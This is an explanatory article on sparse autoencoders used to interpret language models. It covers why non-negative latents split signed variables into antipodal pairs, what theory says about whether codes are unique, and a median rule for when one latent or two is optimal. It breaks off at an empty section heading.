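# Antipodal latent pairs in sparse autoencoders and the signed variables they may represent

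## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is an antipodal pair of latents?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, each weighted by how much of it is present. In the standard designs, these weights can't be negative. A quantity that can move either way from a neutral point, such as how favourable or unfavourable a passage is, therefore tends to take up two entries in the list, called an antipodal pair because they point in opposite directions.

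Sparse autoencoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. Laboratories now publish large collections of them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google, 2025) released sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduced a similar open collection for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Users of these collections need to know how to interpret two latents that point in opposite directions.

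### Activation vectors and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. One can picture a vector of n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning on their own. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, a single neuron (one entry of the vector) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

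Directions in the space have proved easier to interpret than single entries. In the classic example from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a general form of this idea, called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network stores a feature, meaning some property of its input, as a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

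The hypothesis holds for some features but not others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong version, which says that every feature is a direction. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A claim that a network represents some quantity along one line therefore applies only to that quantity, in that model and at that layer.

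A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that training can use these directions to store more than n features, a scheme they named superposition. The stored features interfere, so one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of others, but this does little harm when most features are absent most of the time. If language models use superposition, a list of their feature directions must be longer than n. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders with lists of between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

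### The encoder, the decoder and the training goal

Let x be an activation vector with n entries, and let M, usually much larger than n, be the number of directions to learn. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, a sparse autoencoder consists of two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first equation, the encoder, turns x into the code f(x), a list of M numbers. W_enc is a matrix with M rows and n columns, b_enc is a list of M constants, and σ is an activation function that sets most of the M results to zero. The second equation, the decoder, turns the code into x̂, an approximation of x. W_dec is a matrix with n rows and M columns, and b_dec is a list of n constants.

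Each of the M units is a latent. Latent i has an encoder direction, row i of W_enc. The dot product of that row with x, plus the latent's constant in b_enc, gives its pre-activation, the raw number that σ then keeps or discards. The latent also has a decoder direction d_i, column i of W_dec, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value f_i:

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M

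The set of all decoder directions is called the dictionary. The constant vector b_dec, called the offset, is the decoder's output when every latent is zero, so the latents describe displacements from it. Some versions also subtract the offset from x before encoding, which only changes the constants in b_enc. Many papers call the latents "features". *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for an entry of the autoencoder's hidden layer, which distinguishes the parts of the autoencoder from whatever the network itself represents.

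Nobody specifies in advance which directions the autoencoder should find. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make a loss small, on average, over a very large set of activation vectors:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its approximation. The second penalizes codes that use many latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. S can be either L0, the number of active (nonzero) latents, or L1, the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. L0 is the quantity researchers care about, but it changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for ordinary training methods. Early sparse autoencoders therefore used L1 as a stand-in.

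The L1 penalty has two side effects. The first is shrinkage, where latents take values that are too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* with a single latent whose correct value is 1. With λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½, half the correct value. The second is that the autoencoder can halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder direction at length 1.

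### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

Three activation functions are common in sparse autoencoders. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for example, uses JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 3, TopK ones for GPT-2 Small and ReLU ones for Mistral-7B.

ReLU keeps a pre-activation z if it is positive and otherwise returns zero, which can be written as max(z, 0). JumpReLU keeps z only if it exceeds a positive threshold θ, learned separately for each latent. The threshold removes weak positive pre-activations, which are often noise, without reducing the strong ones. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty because k directly fixes the number of active latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

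Suppose four latents have pre-activations 0.2, −3, 4 and 0.9. ReLU returns 0.2, 0, 4 and 0.9. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 returns 0, 0, 4 and 0.9, and TopK with k = 1 returns 0, 0, 4 and 0. All three set the −3 to 0, even though only the 4 is larger in magnitude. TopK could let a negative number through if fewer than k pre-activations were positive. Gao and colleagues add a ReLU to prevent this, and report that it makes no visible difference to training, since the k largest values are almost always positive.

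Sparsity does not require latents to be non-negative. In classical sparse coding, the older method from which sparse autoencoders descend, coefficients can be positive or negative, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each solve an optimisation problem. Each finds the non-negative code closest to the pre-activations, subject to a penalty or limit on the use of latents. An L1 penalty yields ReLU (shifted down by the size of the penalty), an L0 penalty yields JumpReLU, and a limit of k active latents yields TopK. In each case, non-negativity is a separate constraint that could be dropped.

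In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) calls the ban "a common but non-essential choice" that reflects the idea that components contribute in one direction. That idea is sensible for many concepts. A text can mention the Golden Gate Bridge prominently, in passing or not at all, but it is hard to say what a negative mention would be.

### Signed variables

Other quantities can be negative as well as positive. For example, the day's temperature relative to the normal for the date can be 6 degrees above, 4 degrees below, or exactly normal, and a single number with a sign covers every case. A signed variable in a neural network is a quantity that the network uses and that varies in both directions along one axis from a neutral value.

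Sentiment is the best-studied candidate for a signed variable in language models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to derive a sentiment direction from positive and negative adjectives. The results largely agreed in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. They then measured where tokens from ordinary web text fell along this direction and had GPT-4 label a sample from each interval. Negative words dominated one end and positive words the other, with a wide band of neutral words between them.

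They also took pairs of film-review phrases with opposite sentiment and, at a single layer of the model Pythia-1.4b, swapped only the component of the activations along the sentiment direction. This reversed the model's sentiment prediction in 53.5% of cases when the direction came from the best of the five methods, 12% to 17% when it came from the other four, and 0.6% when it was random. So the model uses the direction, but the size of the effect depends considerably on the method used to find it.

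The axis also doesn't capture everything that separates praise from complaint. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared activation vectors in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models for matched positive and negative accounts of 221 events, written in several tones and for several audiences. Averaged over many events, the differences between positive and negative versions pointed in almost exactly the same direction (median cosine at least 0.953, where 1 means identical directions). Within a single pair of texts, however, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference. Some of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience.

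### How two latents reproduce one signed variable

A two-dimensional example shows how a sparse autoencoder can represent a signed variable s. The neutral activation vector is (2, 1), and s moves it along the unit vector d = (0.6, 0.8), so the activation vector is (2, 1) + s d. Suppose that the autoencoder's offset is also (2, 1), that latent A has decoder direction d, and that latent B has decoder direction −d.

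| Signed variable s | Activation vector | Latent A | Latent B | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5) |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| −2.5 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 2.5 | (2, 1) + 2.5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (0.5, −1) |

The encoder can compute these values. If latent A has encoder direction d and constant −2, its pre-activation for the vector (5, 5) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 5. Latent B, with encoder direction −d and constant +2, gets −5, which ReLU sets to zero. In general, A's activation is the positive part of s, max(s, 0), and B's is the negative part, max(−s, 0). Both are zero or positive, and the first minus the second is s. (Values of 7 and 2 would also differ by 5, but with a larger sparsity penalty.) JumpReLU gives the same result unless the absolute value of s is below the threshold, in which case both activations are zero.

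Without latent B, the autoencoder cannot reconstruct the third row well. Latent A can only add positive multiples of d, so the squared error is lowest, at 6.25, when A stays at zero. Moving the offset to the low end of the range would let A represent the whole range alone, but whether that is better depends on how often s takes each value.

### What counts as an antipodal pair

Two latents form an antipodal pair when their decoder directions, and usually their encoder directions as well, are nearly opposite. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposite, so an antipodal pair has a cosine near −1. Sun and colleagues found such pairs in autoencoders trained on language models and interpret them as two dictionary entries representing one line.

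Whether two latents form an antipodal pair depends on their decoder directions, not their labels, so identifying a pair requires comparing the vectors. If one latent is active on praise and another on complaint, but their decoder directions are perpendicular, (1, 0) and (0, 1), they have opposite labels without being an antipodal pair. When a mixed review activates each at 3, the reconstruction moves by (3, 3) from the offset. In an antipodal pair, equal activations would cancel and the reconstruction would return to the offset. A cosine near −1 is unlikely to arise by chance in a space of many dimensions. For example, the random direction that Tigges and colleagues used as a control had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of their five sentiment directions.

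Features can also have opposite directions without having opposite meanings. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five unrelated features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept the four most important ones and arranged them as two antipodal pairs because this used the space efficiently.

How common are antipodal pairs in dictionaries trained on real language models? And does such a pair correspond to a single signed variable in the network, split between two latents because their activations can't be negative, or to two separate features that the network represents in opposite directions?

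## What does a nonnegative code settle, and what does it leave open?

Requiring latents to be zero or positive settles which way each decoder direction points, but it doesn't make the dictionary unique. It also allows both latents of an antipodal pair to be active at once, which sparsity prevents.

### Sign flips, reordering and rescaling

Let the columns of a matrix X be N activation vectors. If the reconstruction is exact, then

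X = WZ + b

where W is the dictionary, with one decoder direction per column, and Z holds the codes, with one row per latent and one column per activation vector. The offset b is the same for every column. The product WZ is a sum with one term per latent, w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_M z_M, where w_i is column i of W and z_i is row i of Z.

If latents can be negative, negating both w_i and z_i leaves the sum unchanged. This sign-flip ambiguity applies to each latent separately, so the orientation of each direction is arbitrary and a dictionary of M latents has 2^M equivalent versions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for this in their definition of a reproducible autoencoder: two training runs agree if their dictionaries and codes nearly match after some reordering and sign flips.

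When Z must be non-negative, a latent's sign can't be flipped, because its positive values would become negative. Two trivial changes remain possible. The latents can be reordered, and they can be rescaled by positive factors unless every direction is held at length 1. Mixing latents doesn't work in general. For example, changing (f_1, f_2) to (f_1 + f_2, f_2) keeps every code non-negative, but the reverse change sends (0, 1) to (−1, 1).

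A particular dataset can still allow very different dictionaries. Suppose the data are the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the offset is zero. Unit vectors along the two axes give the codes (2, 1) and (1, 2), while unit vectors through the two data points give (2.24, 0) and (0, 2.24). Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly with nonnegative codes, as does any other pair of directions with the data between them. An L1 penalty favours the directions through the data points, because each code then has an L1 norm of 2.24 instead of 3.

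Fixing the dictionary does not always determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every sparse, continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

### The cost of non-negativity for a signed variable

As Zhu and colleagues argue, a signed variable measured from a neutral point needs both d and −d. The choice of sign is still arbitrary. Reversing the variable's sign exchanges its positive and negative parts, which swaps two latents instead of flipping the sign of one. Suppose latent 812 is active on unusually warm days and latent 4,077 on unusually cold ones. Each has a definite direction, but whether warm or cold is the positive pole depends on how we label the latents, not on the reconstruction.

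The split also uses extra latents. Only if every latent belongs to a pair does it halve the dictionary's capacity, as Nelson and colleagues say it does. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, if a share p of the features behind H latents come in opposed pairs, H(1 − p/2) signed latents would be enough. With 10% of features in pairs, signed latents would reduce the number needed by 5%.

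### The shared increment

For an antipodal pair with directions d and −d, the codes (3, 0) and (5, 2) both reconstruct 3d, because 5d − 2d = 3d. Adding the same positive amount t to both latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged but raises the L1 penalty by 2t, from 3 for (3, 0) to 7 for (5, 2).

Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) prove a general version in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*. If some weighted average of the dictionary's directions is zero, then no non-negative code is unique, because adding any positive multiple of the weights to a code leaves its reconstruction unchanged. An antipodal pair meets this condition with weights of ½ and ½, regardless of the other directions. One exact pair in a dictionary of a million latents therefore makes every code non-unique, even when neither member of the pair is active.

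With any penalty on L1 or L0, the best code never uses both latents of an antipodal pair on the same token. If both are active, subtracting the smaller value from each leaves the reconstruction unchanged, lowers L1 by twice that value and deactivates at least one latent. Finding two opposed latents active on different tokens is therefore weak evidence that two features are mutually exclusive in the network itself, because the penalty would produce the same pattern anyway.

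A trained encoder only approximates the best code, so both latents in an antipodal pair can be active on the same input. Suppose latent A has encoder direction d and constant c_A, and latent B has −d and c_B. Their pre-activations, d·x + c_A and −d·x + c_B, always sum to c_A + c_B, so under ReLU both can be active only if c_A + c_B is positive. With constants of −2 and 2, the latents are never active together, but with −1 and 2, both are active whenever d·x is between 1 and 2.

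### Covering a space without opposed pairs

A non-negative code needs two opposed directions to cover a line, but it can cover a space of two or more dimensions without any opposed pairs. A set of vectors positively spans a space if every vector in the space is a sum of non-negative multiples of them, and it is a positive basis if no proper subset also positively spans the space. Davis proved in 1954 that a positive basis of an n-dimensional space has at least n + 1 and at most 2n vectors. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (Mondal, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of each extreme. The minimum example consists of the n axis directions and the negative of their sum, and the maximum example consists of the n axis directions and their opposites.

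The lower limit follows from another of Davis's results, which *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (2015) restates: removing one vector from a positive basis leaves a set that still spans the space if coefficients can have either sign. Spanning takes at least n vectors, so the basis must have at least n + 1. At the upper limit, a positive basis of 2n vectors always consists of n opposed pairs, a classical result that *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) attributes to Davis and McKinney.

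Both arrangements would fit easily into a typical dictionary. The activation vectors of Pythia-1B have 2,048 entries, so the two limits are 2,049 and 4,096, while *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* trained dictionaries of up to 32,768 latents on them. Full coverage also doesn't require any two directions to be nearly opposite. If n + 1 directions are spread evenly in n dimensions, the cosine between any two of them is −1/n. In 2,048 dimensions that is about −0.0005, so the directions are almost perpendicular. If antipodal pairs are common in trained dictionaries, the need to cover the space with non-negative codes doesn't explain them.

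Opposed pairs can represent some vectors in the plane with fewer active latents and less total activation. For example, three unit vectors at 90, 210 and 330 degrees positively span the plane, and (−1, 0) is 0.58 times the one at 90 degrees plus 1.15 times the one at 210 degrees. With opposed pairs on the two axes, a single latent with activation 1 is enough. The table compares the codes with the smallest total activation for this vector and three others.

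| Vector | Three directions: active latents | Three directions: L1 | Two opposed pairs: active latents | Two opposed pairs: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.87, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |

The pairs give a lower sparsity penalty for data that lie along the axes on both sides of zero, as they would if the network represented two signed variables that rarely left neutral at the same time. For data on the three rays at 90, 210 and 330 degrees, the three directions give a lower penalty and need one latent fewer. But the three directions would make a horizontal signed variable harder to recognise. At −1 it activates the latents at 90 and 210 degrees, and at +1 those at 90 and 330 degrees, so the latent at 90 degrees is active for both signs.

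The shared increment isn't specific to pairs either. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Mondal and colleagues show that in every positively spanning set, some combination of the vectors with all coefficients above zero sums to zero. Large dictionaries are likely to have such a combination even if their directions are random. Wang and colleagues report that when there are more than twice as many random directions as dimensions, the probability that some weighted average of the directions is zero approaches 1 as both numbers grow.

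### Why spark and coherence fail for a pair

Classical sparse coding has theorems that guarantee a unique code, but they assume signed coefficients, and a dictionary that contains both d and −d violates their conditions.

One such condition uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the standard result: if the spark is greater than 2m, any code with at most m active latents is the only such code for its vector. This holds because two such codes differ in at most 2m entries, and if both reconstructed the same vector, their difference would give a linear dependence among at most 2m directions. A dictionary with an antipodal pair has spark 2, because d + (−d) = 0, so the condition fails even for m = 1. Signed codes are not unique in this case, since 3 on d and −3 on −d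 give the same vector, but a nonnegative code allows only the first of these.

Coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. A standard theorem guarantees that a code is unique if it has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active latents. Because coherence uses the absolute value, an antipodal pair gives μ = 1, just as two identical directions would, and the guarantee then covers only codes with no active latents. Nelson and colleagues conclude that opposed directions make the relevance of this theory to sparse autoencoders "unclear at best".

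Nelson and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, the approximate restricted isometry property. For any two observed codes, every combination of the latents active in either code, with positive or negative coefficients, must have roughly the same length as its reconstruction. An antipodal pair also fails this test. If one input activates d and another activates −d, the requirement applies to the combination (1, 1), whose reconstruction, d + (−d), has length zero. They therefore allow latents to be negative before applying the test.

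*Position* (2025) argues that interpretability research should aim for consistent features across training runs. It proves that a TopK autoencoder has a spark above 2k if its reconstruction error is zero and every possible code with k active latents occurs on its training data. When k is 2 or more, this result doesn't solve the problem for an autoencoder with an exact antipodal pair, because that autoencoder can't meet the second condition. The codes (3, 0) and (5, 2) decode to the same activation vector, and the encoder produces only one code per vector.

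### Conditions for non-negative codes

*Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (Zhao, 2013) gives an exact condition for a nonnegative code to be the unique one with the lowest L1 norm. There must be a vector u whose dot product is 1 with every active direction and less than 1 with every inactive one. The active directions must also be linearly independent once each has been extended by an extra entry of 1. The corresponding condition for signed codes requires the absolute value of the dot product with each inactive direction to be less than 1. This difference matters for an antipodal pair with one active direction, because the inactive direction's dot product with u is −1, which satisfies the nonnegative condition but not the signed one.

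Suppose a pair with directions d and −d has the code (3, 0), and let u = d. The dot product of u with the active direction, d, is 1, and with the inactive direction, −d, it is −1. The code passes the non-negative condition because −1 is less than 1, but it would fail the signed condition because the absolute value of −1 is not below 1. The code (5, 2) fails even the non-negative condition, because both directions are active and no u can have a dot product of 1 with both d and −d.

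A non-negative code with one active latent always passes if all directions are distinct and have length 1, since every other direction then has a cosine below 1 with the active one. A code with several active latents can fail because of inactive directions that lie between the active ones. For example, if the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both active, then u is (1, 1). An inactive direction of (−1, 0) has a dot product of −1 with u and doesn't affect uniqueness, but (0.71, 0.71) has a dot product of 1.41 and breaks uniqueness, because it can replace the two active directions with a smaller total activation.

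*Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (2012) describes a related requirement for noisy data, the non-negative irrepresentable condition. Non-negative regression with an L1 penalty can't reliably select the right components unless this condition holds.

All of these results take the dictionary as given. In the plane, the code for (−1, 0) with the lowest sparsity penalty is unique both with three directions and with two opposed pairs, so uniqueness doesn't help to choose between the two dictionaries.

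### Recovering the dictionary

It is harder to determine whether training finds the right directions in the first place. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) shows that some or all of the original directions can be recoverable from noisy data even when the spark condition fails.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a result that covers antipodal pairs. It assumes that non-negative features generate the data, each active independently with the same probability, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Opposed directions meet this last condition because their dot product is −1. The autoencoder has no offset or sparsity penalty, and uses the same matrix to encode and decode. The paper proves that as the features become extremely sparse, the true directions minimise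 the reconstruction error. The idea is that almost every input then has at most one active feature. The latent for that feature gets the correct value, and ReLU sets the others to zero because their pre-activations are zero or less.

They also state that this solution is unique, apart from order, when there are as many latents as features. Their proof works through only two perpendicular features, then asserts the result for every arrangement. For a single pair on a line, one can check uniqueness directly. Only latents with positive weights respond to the input +1, and only those with negative weights respond to −1, so reconstructing both inputs takes one positive weight, a, and one negative weight, b. The reconstructions are then a² and −b², which are correct only if a is 1 and b is −1.

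The requirement on dot products limits the result more severely. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can have no positive dot products among them, and a set of exactly 2n must consist of n perpendicular axes and their opposites. Dictionaries for language models are usually several times larger. The synthetic experiment by Cui and colleagues also exceeds the limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 are allowed. Its latents each responded to fewer features as the features became sparser, which fits the theory, although the theorem doesn't cover this case. Cui and colleagues note that TopK and JumpReLU can also recover features with some positive dot products.

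Recovery fails when features are less sparse. In one of their examples, two features with opposite directions are active together, at 1.0 and 0.8, and the corresponding latents take the values 0.2 and 0. No encoder could do better, because the activation vector contains only the difference between the two contributions. A single signed variable with the value 0.2 would produce the same vector.

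## When does the best dictionary use two latents for one axis, and when one?

To represent a variable that moves along a line, an autoencoder with non-negative latents can either place its offset inside the variable's range and use two latents that point in opposite directions, or place the offset at one end and use a single latent. Dorrell finds that, under a small L1 penalty, the dictionary with the lowest loss needs only one latent when at least half of the data sit at one end of the range. Otherwise it uses two.

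### The optimisation problem

Suppose each data point is a single number x. Dorrell minimises the average, over all data points, of

(x − x̂)² + 2λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the code, because the latents are never negative, and the 2 only simplifies later formulas. Every decoder direction has length 1, so on a line each latent points either up (+1) or down (−1). The optimisation sets the dictionary, the offset b and the latents' values for every data point without an encoder. This is ideal dictionary learning, which a real autoencoder can generally only approximate.

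Fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1 does not change the result. Some autoencoders instead leave the lengths free and multiply each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction in the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty. Dorrell shows that the two versions have the same best solutions, up to rescaling.

### What the best code looks like

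The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the standard test for a minimum when some quantities can't fall below zero. Here they limit the residual r = x − x̂, the part of a data point that the reconstruction misses. Raising an upward latent by a tiny amount t lowers the squared error by 2rt and raises the penalty by 2λt. At the minimum no such change can reduce the loss, which gives three conditions when the dictionary contains both directions:

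- If an upward latent is active, r is exactly λ.
- If a downward latent is active, r is exactly −λ.
- If no latent is active, r is between −λ and λ.

An upward and a downward latent are therefore never active on the same data point. With one latent of each kind, A pointing up and B pointing down, the conditions fix both values:

A = max(x − b − λ, 0)

B = max(b − x − λ, 0)

These are the positive and negative parts of x − b, each reduced by λ. For example, if b = 0 and λ = 0.1, A is 1.9 when x = 2, B is 1.9 when x = −2, and neither is active when x = 0.05.

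A ReLU encoder can compute both values exactly, with constants of −b − λ for A and b − λ for B, so an autoencoder can reach the ideal solution for data on a line.

The condition on the residual also holds approximately in a language model. Dorrell examined an autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Its training settings imply a typical λ of 2.32. If its codes were optimal, the residual along an active latent's direction would have size λ. The measured median was 2.38, with 90% of latents between 2.07 and 2.70.

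### Why a third latent doesn't help

Suppose most of the data lie between −1 and 1, with a small cluster of unusual values at 10. Adding a third latent for the cluster can't lower the loss, because every direction has length 1. With a small penalty and the offset at 0, each point in the cluster needs a total activation of about 10, whether that comes from latent A, the new latent or a mixture of the two.

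By the same reasoning, a dictionary with more than two latents does no better on a line than a dictionary with two. Activity can move between latents that point the same way without changing the reconstruction or the penalty, so one upward latent and one downward latent can always replace the full set.

Dorrell's first proof of this is longer and uses an equivalent loss that depends only on the code. Every latent's KKT condition then contains the same numbers a_i, one for each data point. If latent d has total activity μ_d and decoder weight α_d, then μ_d − α_d a_i must be zero wherever the latent is active and nonnegative everywhere else. So a_i equals μ_d/α_d on every data point that activates latent d.

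If two latents with positive decoder weights had different ratios, they couldn't be active on the same data point, because a_i would need two values at once. Where the first is active, the second's condition would require the second ratio to be at least as large as the first. Where the second is active, the first's condition would require the reverse. The ratios must therefore be equal. The same argument applies to negative weights, so there are at most two groups of latents. Their ratios are 1 and −1, which agrees with the conditions above because a_i is the residual divided by λ.

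Either group can still contain several latents. Two could be scaled copies of each other, or one could encode some of the data points and the other the rest, with no change in the loss. Dorrell trained ten non-negative latents to encode a scalar variable. Gradient descent left eight at zero, and the other two matched the predicted functions. The theory doesn't explain why gradient descent reached the two-latent solution rather than an equally good alternative, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained dictionary will contain only one pair for each axis.

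### The median rule

The best offset determines whether both latents are needed. A data point at distance D from the offset, with D greater than λ, leaves a squared error of λ² and activates a latent at D − λ. Its total cost is

λ² + 2λ(D − λ) = 2λD − λ²

When λ is small, the λ² term is negligible and the loss is proportional to D. The best offset is then the median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. Moving the offset up slightly brings it closer to every value above it and takes it further from every value below it, so the average distance falls as long as more of the data lie above than below.

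If more than half of the data sit at the lowest value, the median, and therefore the offset, is that value. No data lie below it, so the downward latent is never active and one latent is enough. If more than half sit at the highest value, the upward latent is the one that is never active. If exactly half sit at either extreme, one latent and two give the same loss.

The residuals lead to the same threshold. Suppose a dictionary has only an upward latent, which is inactive on the share q of the data where the variable is at its minimum and active on the rest. The active points all have a residual of λ. Because the best offset makes the residuals average zero, the points at the minimum must have a residual of −λ(1 − q)/q. If q is 0.6, that is −0.67λ, which is within the allowed range. If q is 0.4, it is −1.5λ, and adding a downward latent would reduce the loss. The boundary is at q = ½, where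 the residual is −λ. In a simulation, Dorrell varied how often the variable took its minimum value and found that only one latent was active once that share passed one half, as predicted.

### Three examples

In each of these examples, λ is small enough to ignore shrinkage, and the cost is the average total activation.

In the first case, the variable takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. A single latent measured from −2 has activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 2.0. A pair measured from the median, 0, has total activations of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, an average of 1.2. The pair therefore has a lower penalty on total activation. Each of its latents is active on 40% of the data, while the single latent would be active on 80%.

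In the second example, the value is 0 in 60% of cases, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 10% each. The median is 0, which is also the minimum. One latent measured from there has an average activation of 1.0. Raising the offset to some b between 0 and 1 lowers that latent's activation by b in the 40% of cases with larger values, but a second latent must then activate at b in the 60% that are zero. The total average activation rises to 1.0 + 0.2b, which is 1.2 with the offset at 1, so a pair always has a higher total than one latent.

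In the third example, the variable is 0 in 80% of cases, +1 in 10% and −1 in 10%. A pair of latents measured from 0 has an average total activation of 0.2. A single latent measured from −1 has an average activation of 1.0, because it has to take the value 1 whenever the variable is 0.

### "Sparse" means often at one end

Dorrell summarises the rule as one latent for a sparse variable and two for a dense one. This is easy to misread because sparsity here means the share of data points at the variable's minimum. The variable in the third example needs two latents because only 10% of data points are at its minimum. Most people would call it sparse, since it is zero 80% of the time, but zero is in the middle of its range.

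Making the variable rarer doesn't change this. If +1 and −1 each occur in 0.1% of cases, the sparsity penalty is 0.002 for a pair and still 1.0 for a single latent. Each latent in the pair would be active far less often than the 10% of tokens that counts as dense. The theory therefore predicts antipodal pairs for rare signed variables as well as common ones. If pairs occur mainly among dense latents, as Sun and colleagues found, the median rule alone doesn't explain why. Most rare features in language models may be one-sided, or training may fail to find the rare pairs.

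The rule also produces pairs for variables that are never negative. If the five values in the first example were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the comparison between one latent and two would be the same, with the pair measured from 2. One latent would be active when the quantity is larger than usual and the other when it is smaller, even though the quantity has no natural neutral point.

The pair may not split at the neutral point, even when one exists. Suppose an autoencoder's training data consist mostly of favourable reviews, with sentiment at −1 in 10% of cases, 0 in 20%, 1 in 40% and 2 in 30%. The pair splits at the median, which is 1, so the downward latent is active on neutral texts as well as negative ones. A researcher looking at its activations would find twice as many neutral texts as negative ones, and might not recognise the latent as one half of a sentiment axis.

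### Larger penalties

With a larger λ, neither latent activates on data close to the offset. In the first example, a λ of 0.5 gives latent A the values 0.5 and 1.5 for x = 1 and x = 2. A λ of 1 makes it inactive at x = 1, so each latent is active on only 20% of the data. A λ of 2 keeps both latents at zero on all the data.

This zone around the offset matters because real activations rarely return to exactly the same minimum. Suppose a feature is absent in 60% of cases, but noise spreads these over two values, 0 (40%) and 0.1 (20%). The remaining 40% are divided equally among 1, 2, 3 and 4. The median is 0.1, so with a tiny λ the best dictionary would add a second latent to reproduce the gap between 0.1 and 0. With λ = 0.2, the best offset is about 0.17. Both low values are within 0.2 of it, so one latent is enough. In general, one latent is enough whenever all the data on one side of the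 offset lie within λ of it.

The best offset also shifts from the median towards the mean as λ grows, because it minimises a loss that is quadratic in distance for data within λ of the offset and linear beyond that. Dorrell derives the one-half threshold only for small λ and expects it to change somewhat for larger values.

### More than one axis

The derivation covers a single line, but a language model's activation vectors combine many variables. A single offset can still center every variable at its own median, even when there are more variables than dimensions. If variable k has direction d_k and median m_k, the offset can be m_1 d_1 + m_2 d_2 + ….

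But if two variables often leave their medians together, the best dictionary may not keep them separate, because one latent that points in the combined direction can represent both with less total activation than two separate latents. A wide enough dictionary has a latent for every ray from the offset that contains data. When the data lie on a line through the offset, there are at most two such rays. The rule is therefore most reliable for a variable that usually varies on its own.

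### Counting active latents instead

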